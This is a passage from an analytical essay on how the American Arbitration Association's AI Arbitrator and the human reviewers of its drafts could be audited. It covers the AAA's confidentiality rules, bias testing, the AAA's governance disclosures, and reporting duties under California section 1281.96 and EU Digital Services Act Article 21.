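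Even accurate corrections can go out of date. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence, and a tool trained on their past decisions would keep applying the old reading. Worledge and colleagues built their tool from separate requirements that staff can add, edit or remove. They accept that putting a court's practice into software still makes the practice harder to change, and they call this an open problem.

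Corrections can also go back to the reviewer. Worledge and colleagues note that court staff get feedback from judges and often have months of experience with hundreds of cases. An arbitrator on the AAA's platform may never hear that she missed an email. Once someone has done an audit, sending her the result would take little effort, and it might improve her work faster than retraining would improve the software.

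None of this would help the subcontractor whose award contained the error. If an audit found six months later that the arbitrator had ignored the email, rule R-8 would not let her reopen the decision, and the three-month deadline for asking a court to vacate it would have passed. The AAA could audit some awards before issuing them, or ask parties to agree in advance that an audit may reopen a case within a few weeks, but its current rules provide for neither.

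### Confidentiality and the ban on testimony

Under rule R-9 of the American Arbitration Association's AI rules, the AAA "will keep confidential all matters relating to the arbitration or the award". Under rule R-12, the arbitrator and AAA employees are not competent to testify in a legal proceeding about the case, and the parties will not call them to do so.

Neither rule stops the AAA from auditing itself. It holds the files, the drafts and the awards, and R-12 does not prevent it from asking its arbitrators how they reached a decision. It could probably hire an outside auditor who promised confidentiality, though a sentence in the rules permitting this would remove any doubt. Publishing an overall error rate would not disclose anything about a particular case.

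The rules do prevent outsiders from forcing an audit. A subcontractor that suspects its arbitrator signed without reading cannot question her in court. It also cannot compare its case with others, because the AAA keeps those confidential. There are decent reasons for these restrictions. Businesses often choose arbitration for its privacy. Arbitrators who had to defend their reasoning in court might become cautious or stop taking small cases, but the restrictions also protect those who have done no work.

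Under R-9, the AI's access to case data "is limited and secure", but the rule doesn't specify whether the feedback loop may use an arbitrator's edits in one confidential case to shape drafts in another. Parties who care about confidentiality would want to know, especially if the software could learn about one contractor's pricing and later use it in a competitor's dispute.

Outsiders have a few ways around these limits. R-9 binds only the AAA, so the parties may publish their own awards unless their contract or the law forbids it. A trade association could collect awards from its members, though these would not be a random sample, since losers have more reason to share. The trade association could also test the software directly through the AAA's Resolution Simulator, which is powered by the AI Arbitrator and models how an arbitrator might analyze a dispute before anyone files it. It could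 submit an invented invoice dispute twice, with and without the site manager's email, and see whether the email changes the analysis.

Worledge and colleagues used this method to check their tool for discrimination. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, replacing the defendant's name with names that suggested different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. Tests like these can expose bias in the software, but they don't test the arbitrator who reviews its drafts.

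### What the AAA publishes about its own oversight

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says its AI Governance Committee oversees "compliance, ethics, and model outputs". If the committee reviews outputs, it presumably has figures on their quality, but *AI Governance at the AAA* gives no error rate, override rate or audit result for the AI Arbitrator. It presents principles for accurate, explainable and accountable systems, along with surveys, articles and a course for corporate lawyers. The AAA's standards for other institutions call for monitoring and feedback loops but don't suggest what to measure.

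The American Arbitration Association (AAA) surveyed other organizations, most of them with at least $1 billion in revenue. While 87 percent said they had some form of AI governance, only 22 percent said it was working effectively. The AAA's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* identifies readiness for audits as one of the main weaknesses.

Timing may explain some of the silence. An institution with few or no finished cases has little to report about live performance, and an error rate based on ten awards would mislead people. But timing does not explain why the AAA has not published the results of its 1,000 simulated cases.

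*AI arbitrators*, a pre-launch note by the law firm Travers Smith, suggested that parties would want to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the software's decision in each case, and on what basis. The AAA had not indicated that it would tell them. Combining such disclosures across cases would produce only a public override rate, which would be as ambiguous as a private one.

### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

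Section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure already requires arbitration companies to post a searchable report on individual consumer cases at least every quarter, covering the previous five years. Each entry names the business and the arbitrator, but not the consumer, and gives the type of dispute, who won, the amounts claimed and awarded, the fees and whether the consumer had a lawyer. It also shows how many times the business has previously arbitrated through the same arbitration company. Public Citizen's figures on the National Arbitration Forum came from records of this kind.

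The statute would not cover the invoice dispute, because both sides are businesses, but it could matter a great deal if the AI Arbitrator moves into consumer and employment cases. Researchers could then check whether companies that often use the AI Arbitrator do better over time, or do better with certain arbitrators. They could not tell whether any award was correct, and the statute does not require a company to report whether software drafted the award. Requiring entries for whether software wrote a draft and whether the arbitrator changed the draft's result would fill much of that gap.

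Under Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a user whose post a platform has removed can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body looks at the decision afresh, but its conclusion does not bind the platform. Each body must report to the regulator every year on the number of disputes, their outcomes, the average time taken and any difficulties. Platforms must also publish how often they carried out these bodies' decisions, and give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The AAA has no comparable duty for its drafts.

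According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and they reversed the platform in 52 percent of the cases they closed. That rate cannot be applied to all moderation decisions, because the few that users dispute, out of millions, are probably among the worst. Some reversals are also weak evidence of error, because a body may find for the user by default when the platform fails to supply the disputed content. Even so, the figure shows that an outsider could find many errors.

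| | California, section 1281.96 | EU, Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Arbitration companies | Certified dispute bodies |
| What they report | Details of each consumer case | Yearly totals and outcomes |
| Names the decision maker | Yes | No |
| Includes a second opinion on the decision | No | Yes, if a user disputes it |
| Covers a random sample for accuracy | No | No |

California's records could show favoritism toward frequent users, and the European figures can show errors that users notice. An institution would also need a random audit to find errors that nobody disputes, such as the overlooked email in an award with brief reasons. Confidentiality is a weak argument against publishing the results, because the AAA already posts the arbitrator, the business and the sum awarded for its consumer cases, and an error rate for the AI Arbitrator would reveal far less about anyone.
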